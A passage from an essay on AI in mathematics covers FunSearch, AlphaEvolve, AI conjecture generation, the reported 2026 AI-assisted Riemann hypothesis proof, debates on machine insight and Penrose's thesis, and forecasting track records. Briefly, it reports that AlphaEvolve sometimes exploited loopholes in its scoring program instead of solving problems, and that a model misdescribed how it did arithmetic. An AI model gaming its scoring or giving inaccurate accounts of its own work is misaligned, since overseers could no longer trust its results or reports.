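where c is a constant and r is the injectivity radius, another geometric invariant. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021) gives the proof and shows that r cannot simply be left out.

*Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, a 2021 review of the work, points out that machine learning established only that three particular measurements largely predict the signature. People suspected the connection, invented the natural slope, found the counterexamples and proved the theorem. The network still provided a clue that specialists had missed despite studying the subject intensively.

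### Evolving programs

Google DeepMind's FunSearch pairs a language model with a program that scores its suggestions. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used it on the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). A cap set is a collection of lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the largest possible cap set has four lists, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Nobody knows the largest size for any n above 6.

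FunSearch builds a cap set by adding one list at a time, always choosing the allowed list with the highest priority. The language model writes the short function that assigns priorities. FunSearch runs each function, measures the size of the resulting set, and gives the model two of the better functions to improve on. After about a million attempts, it had found a cap set of 512 lists for n = 8, more than anyone had found before.

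Because FunSearch produces a program and not just a list, people can study how the program works. On a related problem, the researchers noticed that the program treated certain groups of positions symmetrically. They then searched only for sets with that symmetry and found further improvements.

FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve programs hundreds of lines long. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and colleagues tried it on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8.

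AlphaEvolve can also look for a construction that works in infinitely many cases. One problem concerns a p × p × p grid, where p is prime and lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the opposite side. The task is to find a small set of points that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve wrote a program that did this for many values of p, which amounted to a conjecture that the same method always works. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved that p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points are enough for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. AlphaProof then translated the proof into Lean so that software could check it. People posed the problem, but AI systems found the pattern and proved it.

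People also contributed in less obvious ways. AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the subject wrote its instructions. On one problem, the researchers told it only how small a known construction was, without describing it, and it then found constructions of about that size. It also sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring program instead of solving the problem, so the researchers had to write that program carefully. Georgiev and colleagues concluded in 2025 that AlphaEvolve was good at finding results already "within reach of current mathematics" but probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. Their conclusion doesn't cover the general-purpose models that came later.

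A discovery from October 2025 depended heavily on people recognising what a machine had found. Five mathematicians wanted pairs of permutations (ways of ordering a set of items) with a large value of a quantity called the d-invariant. AlphaEvolve wrote about 50 lines of code to construct them. Jordan Ellenberg noticed that about five lines were enough if the number of items was a power of 2. When the group studied those cases, they found that the permutations lying between the two in each pair formed an enormous high-dimensional cube. Quanta Magazine quotes Ellenberg as saying, "We didn’t ask AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes". AlphaEvolve's score measured only the d-invariant, and people saw that the unexpected structure was interesting.

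### Asking a machine for a good question

All these systems look for something people have specified in advance. Researchers have more recently begun asking language models to propose questions worth studying. Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 a published paper and asked for one new conjecture. Their method makes the agent follow citations, record the main theorems it finds, and note how each theorem changes the assumptions or conclusions of an earlier one. They compared this agent with one that was free to choose its own method.

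One of the papers was about Wythoff Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing counters from two piles. A player can take any number from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The paper proves that if you declare finitely many positions to be wins or losses, the losing positions eventually follow nearly the same pattern as before, shifted by a whole number. Both agents used simulations to test whether this holds for a wider family of games and found that it does not. The unrestricted agent returned to the original game and proposed a narrower refinement. The other agent followed the citations to a 2009 paper in which some games in the wider family have fractional shifts. It worked out a formula for the shifts, tested it on random examples, and conjectured that it holds for every game in the family and every finite change.

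Three language models judged the conjectures for 30 papers. They preferred the citation-based method in 50 comparisons and the unrestricted agent in 29, with 11 ties. A mathematician who wrote 12 of the papers preferred the citation-based conjecture for 8 of them, without knowing which method had produced which. The evidence is weak, because the models' preference is no longer statistically significant if each paper counts only once. The models also rated the preferred conjectures as more ambitious but less plausible, and nobody has proved any of them. Since the experiment compared two AI methods, it does not show how the conjectures would compare with a mathematician's.

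AI systems can now generate conjectures easily, but choosing between them is difficult. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) describes a system that used GPT-5 to generate 78 conjectures about primes, and acknowledges that people often still have to judge whether such conjectures are new and important. The paper also describes an earlier system that wrote more than 12,000 conjectures in Lean. About 3,700 remained after a filter removed invalid statements and those that Lean could prove automatically, but a statement can pass that filter and still be uninteresting.

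Another approach is to score a conjecture by comparing it with a published theorem. The grading instructions in *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) give half marks to many conjectures that are very different from the published theorem but not clearly bad. This kind of test measures whether a model can anticipate mathematicians, and it could undervalue original ideas.

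### Can a program learn mathematical taste?

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested whether a simple formula could predict which theorems contributors to Lean's mathematical library list as main results, which they often do at the top of a file. The formula used measurements such as the lengths of the statement and proof and the range of subjects the proof draws on. Given one listed and one unlisted theorem from the same area, it ranked the listed one higher 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model that saw only the statements did so 76% of the time, and combining the two raised the figure to 81%.

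The preferences were also similar across groups. A single set of weights worked nearly as well as separate ones for predicting which theorems contributors listed, which appeared on lists of famous results, and which had names. Theorems with short statements and long, wide-ranging proofs tended to score well.

This is some evidence against Penrose's view that no algorithm can make the judgements that guide mathematicians, since crude measurements already predict many of those judgements. But the formula falls well short of good mathematical taste. It chose only among theorems that people had already judged worth including in the library, and many of its measurements require a finished proof, which a new conjecture doesn't have.

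### Theory-building

The most ambitious form of the objection concerns whole theories. Alexander Grothendieck rebuilt algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, around new, much more general concepts. In such work, finding the right concepts can be harder than proving the theorems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) says one of his best theorems takes only a few pages to prove "once you get the preliminaries right".

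When Aaronson wrote about the unit distance result in May 2026, some commenters replied that Erdős's problems had never been "serious" mathematics and that AI had not touched "Grothendieck-style theory-building". He asked them to consider how much AI had improved in four years, and whether anyone seriously doubted that future models would solve major problems in algebraic geometry. He also asked doubters who didn't believe in something like Penrose's microtubules what exactly they thought the ceiling would be, and why.

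His reply puts the burden of proof on people who claim there is a permanent limit, but it mostly concerns solving problems, and a model could solve a problem in algebraic geometry without inventing a theory. Later events have supported him on problem-solving. The Riemann hypothesis was serious mathematics, and Levent Alpöge says Claude supplied many of the ideas in the proof they completed in November. Machines can also find unfamiliar approaches to smaller problems. Nature (2026) reports that Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve an Erdős problem with a strategy that surprised specialists.

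There is much less evidence of theory-building. In August 2026, Schneier wrote in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a mathematical problem. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra "isn’t building new branches of mathematics", as The Algorithmic Bridge reports. In November, the company Axiom announced Lean versions of the Weil conjectures, whose proof relies on Grothendieck's work, and of the Stacks Project, a huge reference work on modern algebraic geometry, but both translate theories that people had already built.

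It may also be too early to tell. Mathematicians usually need years to find out whether a new concept is useful, and the strongest models are only a few months old.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed an "Einstein Test" of originality in physics. To pass, an AI system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*). Limiting the training data would keep the system from repeating an answer it had read. Spektrum's *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens* reports that researchers are already examining whether models trained only on historical knowledge can retrace major discoveries.

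A model that passed would have formed a new theory that it had not been shown. A failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from. The test also isn't purely about inventing mathematics, since Riemann and others had already developed the geometry of curved spaces that Einstein used.

Zahavy (2026) predicts in *LLMs can't jump* that language models would fail at this kind of discovery. He argues that they could derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but not come up with the assumptions themselves, because these did not follow logically from earlier theories and there was too little experimental data to infer them from.

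### Why a gap would not confirm the thesis

Gödel's theorem concerns which statements a formal system can prove, and implies nothing about which statements are interesting or which concepts are worth defining. A simple program can list every statement in a formal language, including every conjecture that anyone will ever express in it. The difficulty is picking out the good ones. Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, but nobody can prove the same about picking out good conjectures, because "good" has no exact definition here.

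Machines might also be worse at posing questions than at answering them because they get less useful feedback on the questions. Developers can train a prover on millions of attempts because Lean can check whether each one succeeded, but no program can check which conjectures mathematicians will still care about in twenty years. A system might therefore lack taste in conjectures even if taste is entirely computable.

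The discoveries so far weaken the practical reading a little, and an AI system that built a theory mathematicians wanted to use would weaken it much more. If AI systems kept failing to do this, we still wouldn't know whether the problem was computation itself or the way people had built and trained them. Zahavy thinks language models are structurally incapable of Einstein's kind of leap, and suggests overcoming this by giving AI systems a realistic model of the physical world, which would itself be a computer program.

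## Does producing a proof show insight?

Someone who believes in special human insight can accept every machine result and still deny that any of them shows insight. On this view, mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and they can't learn that from a proof nobody can follow. For example, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper.

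### Proofs that people can share

In December 2026 the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof is special because it lets you believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians rely on each other's results in practice, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone. De Toffoli and Duede think proofs can do this only if experts can grasp the ideas and pass them on. A machine can check a formal proof without grasping any ideas. Many mathematicians regard formal proofs as the ideal, but De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the large number produced by AI systems may make mathematicians look for a different ideal.

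Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems, proofs and counterexamples the "residue" of mathematics. For Collas, the product is human understanding, which includes judging which definitions are worth making. A theorem helps to transmit that understanding, but each reader has to rebuild it. In August, OpenAI reported solving ten problems that had long been open, for roughly $2,000 of computing each. Collas concludes that the cost of the residue is falling towards zero, while understanding remains scarce.

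The computer scientist Oded Goldreich makes a similar distinction in *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians*. A proof can convince us that a claim is true, and it can also help us understand why. If we only want to use the claim as a tool, being convinced may be enough.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) says that mathematicians who solve a problem want a proof that is generated, verified and clearly explained. They also want other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and the result eventually to enter the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI has mostly sped up generation and verification, so Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can absorb them. He suggests that authors publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He regards a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even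 if software has verified it.

Tao's account starts with an existing problem. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) objects that this leaves out an earlier kind of insight. Before Turing could prove anything about computation in 1936, he had to notice that a clerk mechanically following a rulebook could be studied as a mathematical object.

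### A proof its author could not explain

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was incomplete by Tao's rule when it appeared. Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. He had to paraphrase Claude's summaries where Claude was the expert, and he warned that the result might make no sense. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

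Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that it would be inappropriate to post such "slop". Three days later he admitted that the number was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he had decided he could not produce anything readable, so he had made the document as long as possible. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and he thought most of that was probably unnecessary too.

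Some people had already used the larger number as evidence. The day before Alpöge's admission, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, cited the 250,000 pages in arguing that the result might not be very useful or innovative. But the first version's length says little about how complicated the proof needs to be. By November 25 there was a version with 76,000 lines of Lean, less than half a percent of the original. (McBurnett describes a rewrite by Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, as having about 300,000 lines. This may be a different count of the same proof.)

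People who call the result empty often conflate three claims: that the proof gives people no understanding, that Claude found it by blind search, and that Claude doesn't understand it. Any of these could be true without the others.

### What people have learned from machine proofs

The broad structure of the Riemann proof is already fairly clear. Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and summarises it roughly as follows:

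1. A difficult estimate limits how far certain weighted sums over primes can rise above their expected size. It applies throughout ranges from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y.
2. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would be incompatible with this limit, so there are no zeros there.
3. Any zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image to the right, so there are none on the left either.

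Naskręcki says the last two steps are well understood. The difficulty is in the estimate, which uses the long chains of theta lifts that Claude proposed. Buzzard's question has therefore narrowed to why the estimate holds.

Nobody has yet given a complete, readable answer. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) posted a 164-page guide on November 21, the day after the announcement, and expanded it to 265 pages a day later. He wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide reduces the main estimate to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but does not fully prove any of them. According to McBurnett, Jimmie Adriazola directed Claude to draft a 73-page account that lists the steps it still assumes without proof. Mathematicians are also teaching each other the proof in the usual way. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof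 of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them attended a talk by Thorne in Cambridge on December 1.

So the claim that this proof gives people no understanding was nearly true on November 20 and is becoming less true. It was never true of machine proofs in general. Gowers could summarise the disproof of the unit distance conjecture in a few hints, and nine mathematicians soon published a shorter version. On July 20 Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial map can undo another. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) cites a "digestion" of it by Tao, dated the next day.

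AI systems can also write readable proofs themselves. In the second round of the First Proof test, experts refereed the answers for exposition as well as correctness. Tao reports that for seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a solution that referees considered essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions. But he thinks AI-written proofs often dwell on trivialities and rush through the most interesting parts. Alpöge gives an example from the long version of his proof, where the first theorem began by observing that a real number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½.

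A better-written proof could be pleasant to read but hard to learn from if every step looks equally easy. Tao points out that human authors leave traces of what they found hard, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers use these to decide where to slow down.

A proof can also be readable but incorrect. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated Alessandro Masullo's human-written manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that correctness, in the sense that someone could formalise the proof, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics. Alfred Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem contained an important idea,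 which supports the claim that correctness is not necessary. The original Lean files for the Riemann hypothesis support the claim that it is not sufficient.

De Toffoli and Duede's standard is therefore reasonable for what mathematicians should want, but it does not measure the insight of whoever found the proof. If someone finished a readable account next year, the Riemann hypothesis would have a proof that meets their standard, but nothing about how Alpöge and Claude found the argument would have changed. People can also have insight without producing a proof that others can share. Bessis says he never wrote down his best theorem. He saw it one morning while preparing a conference talk, found the proof obvious, and mentioned the result at the bottom of his last slide.

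### Was it blind search?

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador says he thinks Claude's approach looks like that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more moves than any person could. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, maps how many areas of mathematics the proof draws on and how often its steps connect them. The map describes the finished proof, so it can't show how many bad ideas Claude considered or how it chose between them.

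A simple calculation rules out the most literal version of the claim, that the proof was found by blind search. Suppose only one in every hundred lines of the 76,000-line version involved a real choice, and each choice had just two options. There would still be 2^760 combinations, or about 10^229. OpenAI's agents produced 130 billion tokens, about 10^11, while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. Lean could not have narrowed the search enough on its own, because it rejects invalid steps but accepts valid ones that lead nowhere, so something else must have steered the search towards the useful steps.

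For the Riemann hypothesis, part of the answer is that Alpöge steered the AI. Marcus emphasises this, and thinks current AI could not have found the proof alone. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks we will remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook people in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Alpöge's own account falls between these views. But Marcus's explanation cannot account for the unit distance result, because nobody guided the model after giving it the problem.

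The best evidence about the unit distance search is the model's written reasoning, which Arul Shankar found wide-ranging at first and methodical once it reached the right idea. You would expect a selective search to look like this, and it also resembles the judgement between ideas that Penrose attributes to consciousness.

Written reasoning is imperfect evidence. AI companies do not always publish it, and Tao complains that current tools are opaque about how they solve problems. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, he said that people had found "a way to automate outcomes without process", according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*. Some of a model's computation may also never appear in its text.

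Researchers have studied this question by looking inside networks as they do simple arithmetic. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. The network represented each number as angles and used trigonometric identities to add them, rather than just memorising a table of answers. Nobody had programmed this method into it.

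In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's language models added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, in which you carry the 1. A network can therefore learn a method and still describe it wrongly. An explanation given afterward is weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer than the working it writes along the way, because the model uses that working to produce its later steps. Nobody seems to have traced the computation inside a model as it found a research-level proof.

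There is strong evidence that these systems do not search blindly, but it doesn't show that the judgement guiding them involves conscious experience or works the same way as a mathematician's.

### Does the machine understand the proof?

Philosophers of mathematics have traditionally asked what justifies a claim to knowledge. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, points out that mathematicians also want understanding, which is harder to define. Boston Review quotes two recent attempts to define what it means to understand a proof. One defines it as "rationally reconstructing" the proof's "underlying plan", and the other as having the abilities needed to carry out the reasoning successfully.

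Both definitions describe things that a machine could demonstrate. A teacher might test whether a student understands a proof by asking them to summarise the main idea, find a shorter version or adapt it to a new problem. AI systems have done some of this for the Riemann proof by helping to write the guides and shorten the Lean files, though people directed the work. McBurnett also reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to versions of the hypothesis for whole families of number fields, assuming three published theorems. The systems have at least partial understanding by these standards, although neither they nor anyone else yet has a complete, readable explanation of the proof.

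Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, rejects this approach, arguing that computation cannot understand anything. He relies partly on Searle's Chinese room, an argument that does not depend on how well the machine performs. But he also described real understanding as the ability to apply knowledge from one domain in another, and saw almost no progress towards it. The unit distance result, in which a model applied number theory to a problem in geometry, is a clear example of that ability, so his philosophical argument can no longer rely on AI lacking it.

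Collas sets aside whether a machine could have its own understanding, explaining in a footnote that "understanding" in the essay always means human understanding. Collas also says that nothing we know of prevents a system from proposing its own definitions. The argument that theorems are only a residue is therefore about what mathematics is for, and does not support the non-computability thesis.

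### Tutoring experts

The philosopher Theodor Nenu has proposed a test closer to Penrose's own subject. Nenu suggests that an AI system would show that it understood Gödel's theorems if it could tutor experts in them. Tutoring is harder than repeating the proof, because a tutor has to answer unexpected questions and work out why someone is confused.

For example, an expert might ask whether a formal system that proves its own inconsistency must be inconsistent. The answer is no. Suppose Peano arithmetic is consistent, and add to it the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The new system is also consistent, because Peano arithmetic cannot disprove the axiom. Yet the new system proves its own inconsistency. A good tutor would give this example and then explain that answering yes wrongly assumes that a consistent system proves only true statements.

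One reply is that tutoring is still behaviour. Someone following a rule book in Searle's room, or Maudlin's enormous lookup table, could in principle give all the same answers. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that AI doesn't think or reason as people do, and discusses better ways to measure machine cognition.

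A test of behaviour can mislead, as the case of the horse Clever Hans shows. In the early 1900s, Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that the horse was responding to tiny movements that questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number. But Pfungst discovered this with a better test of behaviour, in which he used questioners who did not know the answer and found that the horse usually failed.

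An examiner running Nenu's test should ask questions that are not in any textbook and whose answers the examiner doesn't know in advance. Open problems meet this condition, so the machines behind the 2026 proofs could not have picked up hints about the answer from the people asking. Nobody seems to have run the test. Dunn (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 create *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, an interactive introduction to the hypothesis with a chapter on the proof. It shows that a model can produce teaching material, but making a website does not require answering an expert's follow-up questions.

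If a system passed a strict version of Nenu's test, someone who defines understanding by abilities should accept that it understands Gödel's theorems. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness would still want to know whether the system was conscious, and tutoring could not settle that.

### What the retreat to understanding gives up

Penrose does not seem to have commented publicly on the machine proofs of 2026. FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?* appeared online in November, but the conversation took place in 2024. His closest recent remarks come from an interview, apparently from February 2025. According to a machine-made summary on Tubegraph, he said that AI systems do not know what they are doing and that "artificial cleverness" might be a better name. He compared them to mathematics students who are good at repeating what they have learned but don't understand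 it.

Teachers can usually identify such students by giving them an unfamiliar problem. If the comparison is meant this way, it implies that machines will fail on new problems, but they have now solved several that experts had failed to solve for decades. If Penrose instead meant that a machine could pass every examination without knowing what it was doing, he would be describing Searle's position B, not his own position C.

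Moving from the practical reading to the understanding reading is consistent, but it gives up the difference in behaviour that Penrose's case for C depends on. The brain might still use non-computable physics, but mathematical ability would no longer be a reason to believe that it does.

A defender could instead predict that machines will go on finding proofs but will never learn to explain them well, or to tell the right proof from the first one they find. These are predictions about behaviour, so this would be a return to the practical reading with harder tasks. Gödel's theorem does not support them, because it is not about which explanations people will find helpful. Early evidence from AI-written guides and First Proof counts somewhat against the prediction about explanation, and Tao expects AI systems to get considerably better at explaining proofs. He does think people will remain essential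 to deciding whether the mathematical community accepts a result, but because he believes the community itself has to do this, not because he thinks algorithms lack insight.

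## How should claims that machines cannot do something enter AI forecasts?

Forecasters can assign a probability to each reading of the non-computability thesis instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. They can use Bayes's rule to update these as results come in, then work out how much the probabilities affect a forecast.

### A worked update

For a hypothesis H and some evidence E, the rule is

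P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)].

The prior, P(H), is how likely you thought H was before you saw the evidence, E. P(E | H) is how likely E was if H is true, and P(E | not H) is how likely E was if H is false. The posterior, P(H | E), is how likely you should think H is now that you have seen E.

The numbers in this example are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that at the start of 2026 you gave the practical reading of the thesis a 20% chance of being true. Suppose also that the machine proofs of that year had a 2% chance of happening if it was true and a 30% chance if it was false. The posterior is then

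0.2 × 0.02 / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.004 / 0.244, or about 1.6%.

The table compares this with two variations, each of which changes one input, and with the strict reading.

| Reading | Prior | Chance of the results if true | Chance of the results if false | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | 20% | 2% | 30% | 1.6% |
| Practical, leaving more room for machine success | 20% | 10% | 30% | 7.7% |
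| Practical, with a higher prior | 50% | 2% | 30% | 6.3% |
| Strict | 20% | 25% | 30% | 17% |

The practical reading implies that machines will fail at problems like these, so their success counts heavily against it. The figure is 2% rather than zero because a defender could say that people supplied the insight, or that the problems turned out not to need any. A defender who is more willing to say this would choose something like the 10% in the second row. The results would then count less against the claim, but only because the claim is then a weaker prediction.

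The strict reading does not rule out any particular proof, so its probability hardly changes. The small gap between 25% and 30% is there because people with a non-computable ability might also use it in ordinary mathematics. The understanding reading has no such gap, and its posterior equals its prior.

Only the ratio between the two chances matters. If the results had a 0.2% chance if the practical reading were true and a 3% chance if it were false, the posterior would still be 1.6%. So the fact that the results surprised nearly everyone, including people who thought machines would eventually succeed, does not defend the practical reading.

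Applying the rule separately to each famous proof would also be a mistake. Once a model can solve one such problem, it is much more likely to solve others, so the proofs are not independent evidence. The example therefore treats them as a single piece of evidence. Four separate updates at the 15 to 1 ratio used here would multiply the odds against the practical reading by more than 50,000.

The posterior can then be used in a forecast. Suppose you think AI systems have a 60% chance of solving some problem by 2030 if the practical reading is false, and no chance if it is true. With the 20% prior, your forecast is 0.8 × 60% = 48%. With the 1.6% posterior, it is 59%, so the practical reading now lowers the forecast by only one percentage point. The strict reading doesn't change the forecast even if it has a 17% probability, because it is compatible with machines solving the problem.

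People who choose these numbers after the event can choose them to get the answer they want, so it helps to look at what forecasters wrote down beforehand.

### Olympiad gold by 2025

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about how soon an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave an 8% chance of this happening by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that a system would solve the hardest problem in one of the years up to 2025.

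Google's and OpenAI's systems reached the gold threshold in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that the outcome counted. Neither system solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule.

Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had. By Bayes's rule, someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by two to one. Christiano at first endorsed this figure, then added that a smaller change would be reasonable because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully. The outcome alone does not show that Christiano's 8% estimate was unreasonable, because events with that probability happen about one time in twelve.

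Other forecasters did no better. A 2022 tournament collected predictions from 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks.

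They were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually captured. These forecasts therefore don't show that new technology always arrives sooner than people think.

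### Solving a famous open problem

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has 339 members from industry, academia and policy (Tetlock and Karger, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In August and September 2025, soon after the olympiad golds, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Estimates for 2030 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less.

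In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, superforecaster Dan Mayland explained to Reynolds why he gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He was more optimistic than the panel about the later dates, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

Mayland based his 2% forecast for 2027 on the question's resolution rules. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof appeared in September 2026, so it can't meet this condition before the end of 2027. Mayland's forecast will therefore probably score very well under the official rules, even though an AI system produced a proof more than a year before the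 deadline.

In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, 75 forecasters gave a 0.8% chance that a system would do so before July 2025, and none did. isinlor (2020) had asked whether the next Millennium problem to be solved would be solved by AI. Forecasters' estimate for that question was 38% around November 2025, so they thought people would probably solve it.

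### The Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, just after the olympiad golds, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon" and answered "Obviously not", in a comment the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Litt noted that olympiad contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years. He also said that some or all of the obstacles might soon disappear or already have disappeared. The proof came sixteen months later. Litt had said only that it wasn't clearly coming, which was a fair judgement of the evidence at the time.

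In August 2026 Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude soon gave up and worked on a related question, which was what share of the relevant zeros of the zeta function can be proved to lie on the critical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% do, and Claude raised this to 67.2% after 650 failed ideas. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved". The mathematician James Maynard saw no way for any of these approaches to prove it.

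A proof appeared three months later, but it came from a different method. Maynard's claim was about particular approaches, so the proof does not contradict it. Anyone who took his claim as a forecast about AI in general would have been badly wrong.

Days before the announcement, forecasts still put a proof years away. According to Mowshowitz, Metaculus forecasters expected one in the 2040s as recently as July 2026. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that Terence Tao suggested 2050 about a month before the announcement, and that the central Metaculus estimate was still 2035 only days before it. Many people do not keep their Metaculus forecasts up to date, so the site's users may have expected a proof somewhat sooner. But Williams reports that superforecasters questioned by the Forecasting Research Institute also gave only a 10% chance that AI or people would solve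 any further Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

A few people were more prepared for the proof. The night before the announcement, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. A commenter on his blog claimed to have bet a penny that the hypothesis would be settled by the end of 2027. Among many commenters, someone is likely to guess right by chance, so the bet is weak evidence that the proof was predictable.

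The surprise then pushed some forecasts far in the other direction. On real-money prediction markets, the implied chance that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz thought this was an overreaction, but he also thought 5% had been too low.

### Did forecasters expect a Penrose-type wall?

In May 2026, after the unit distance result, Aaronson raised the possibility that AI mathematicians would soon reach a limit because they lacked Penrose's microtubules "or some other magic human ingredient". He was sceptical, but his main point was that "we’re going to find out empirically before very long". Over the next six months, AI systems solved the problems where most people would have expected such a limit. But nobody had said exactly where the limit was or when machines would reach it, so a believer can still claim that it lies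 further on.

The cautious forecasters mostly gave other reasons for their caution. Litt cited difficulties with long context (keeping track of a lot of material at once), long-term planning and consistency, as well as unclear rewards and a lack of training data. Christiano described his estimate as an intuition, in a field where he had never worked, that the hardest olympiad problems would be very hard for machines. Mayland studied the prize rules and wondered how far to trust a chief executive.

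LEAP's summary of its experts' reasoning doesn't mention Gödel's theorem or non-computability. Experts with low forecasts noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and that training by trial and error might not take a model beyond human experts. Some sounded more like Penrose, writing that the problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" or that current language models fundamentally could not do such work. But several of these experts thought that "entirely new architectures" were the answer. A new neural network architecture is still an algorithm, so they expected a different kind of algorithm to succeed.

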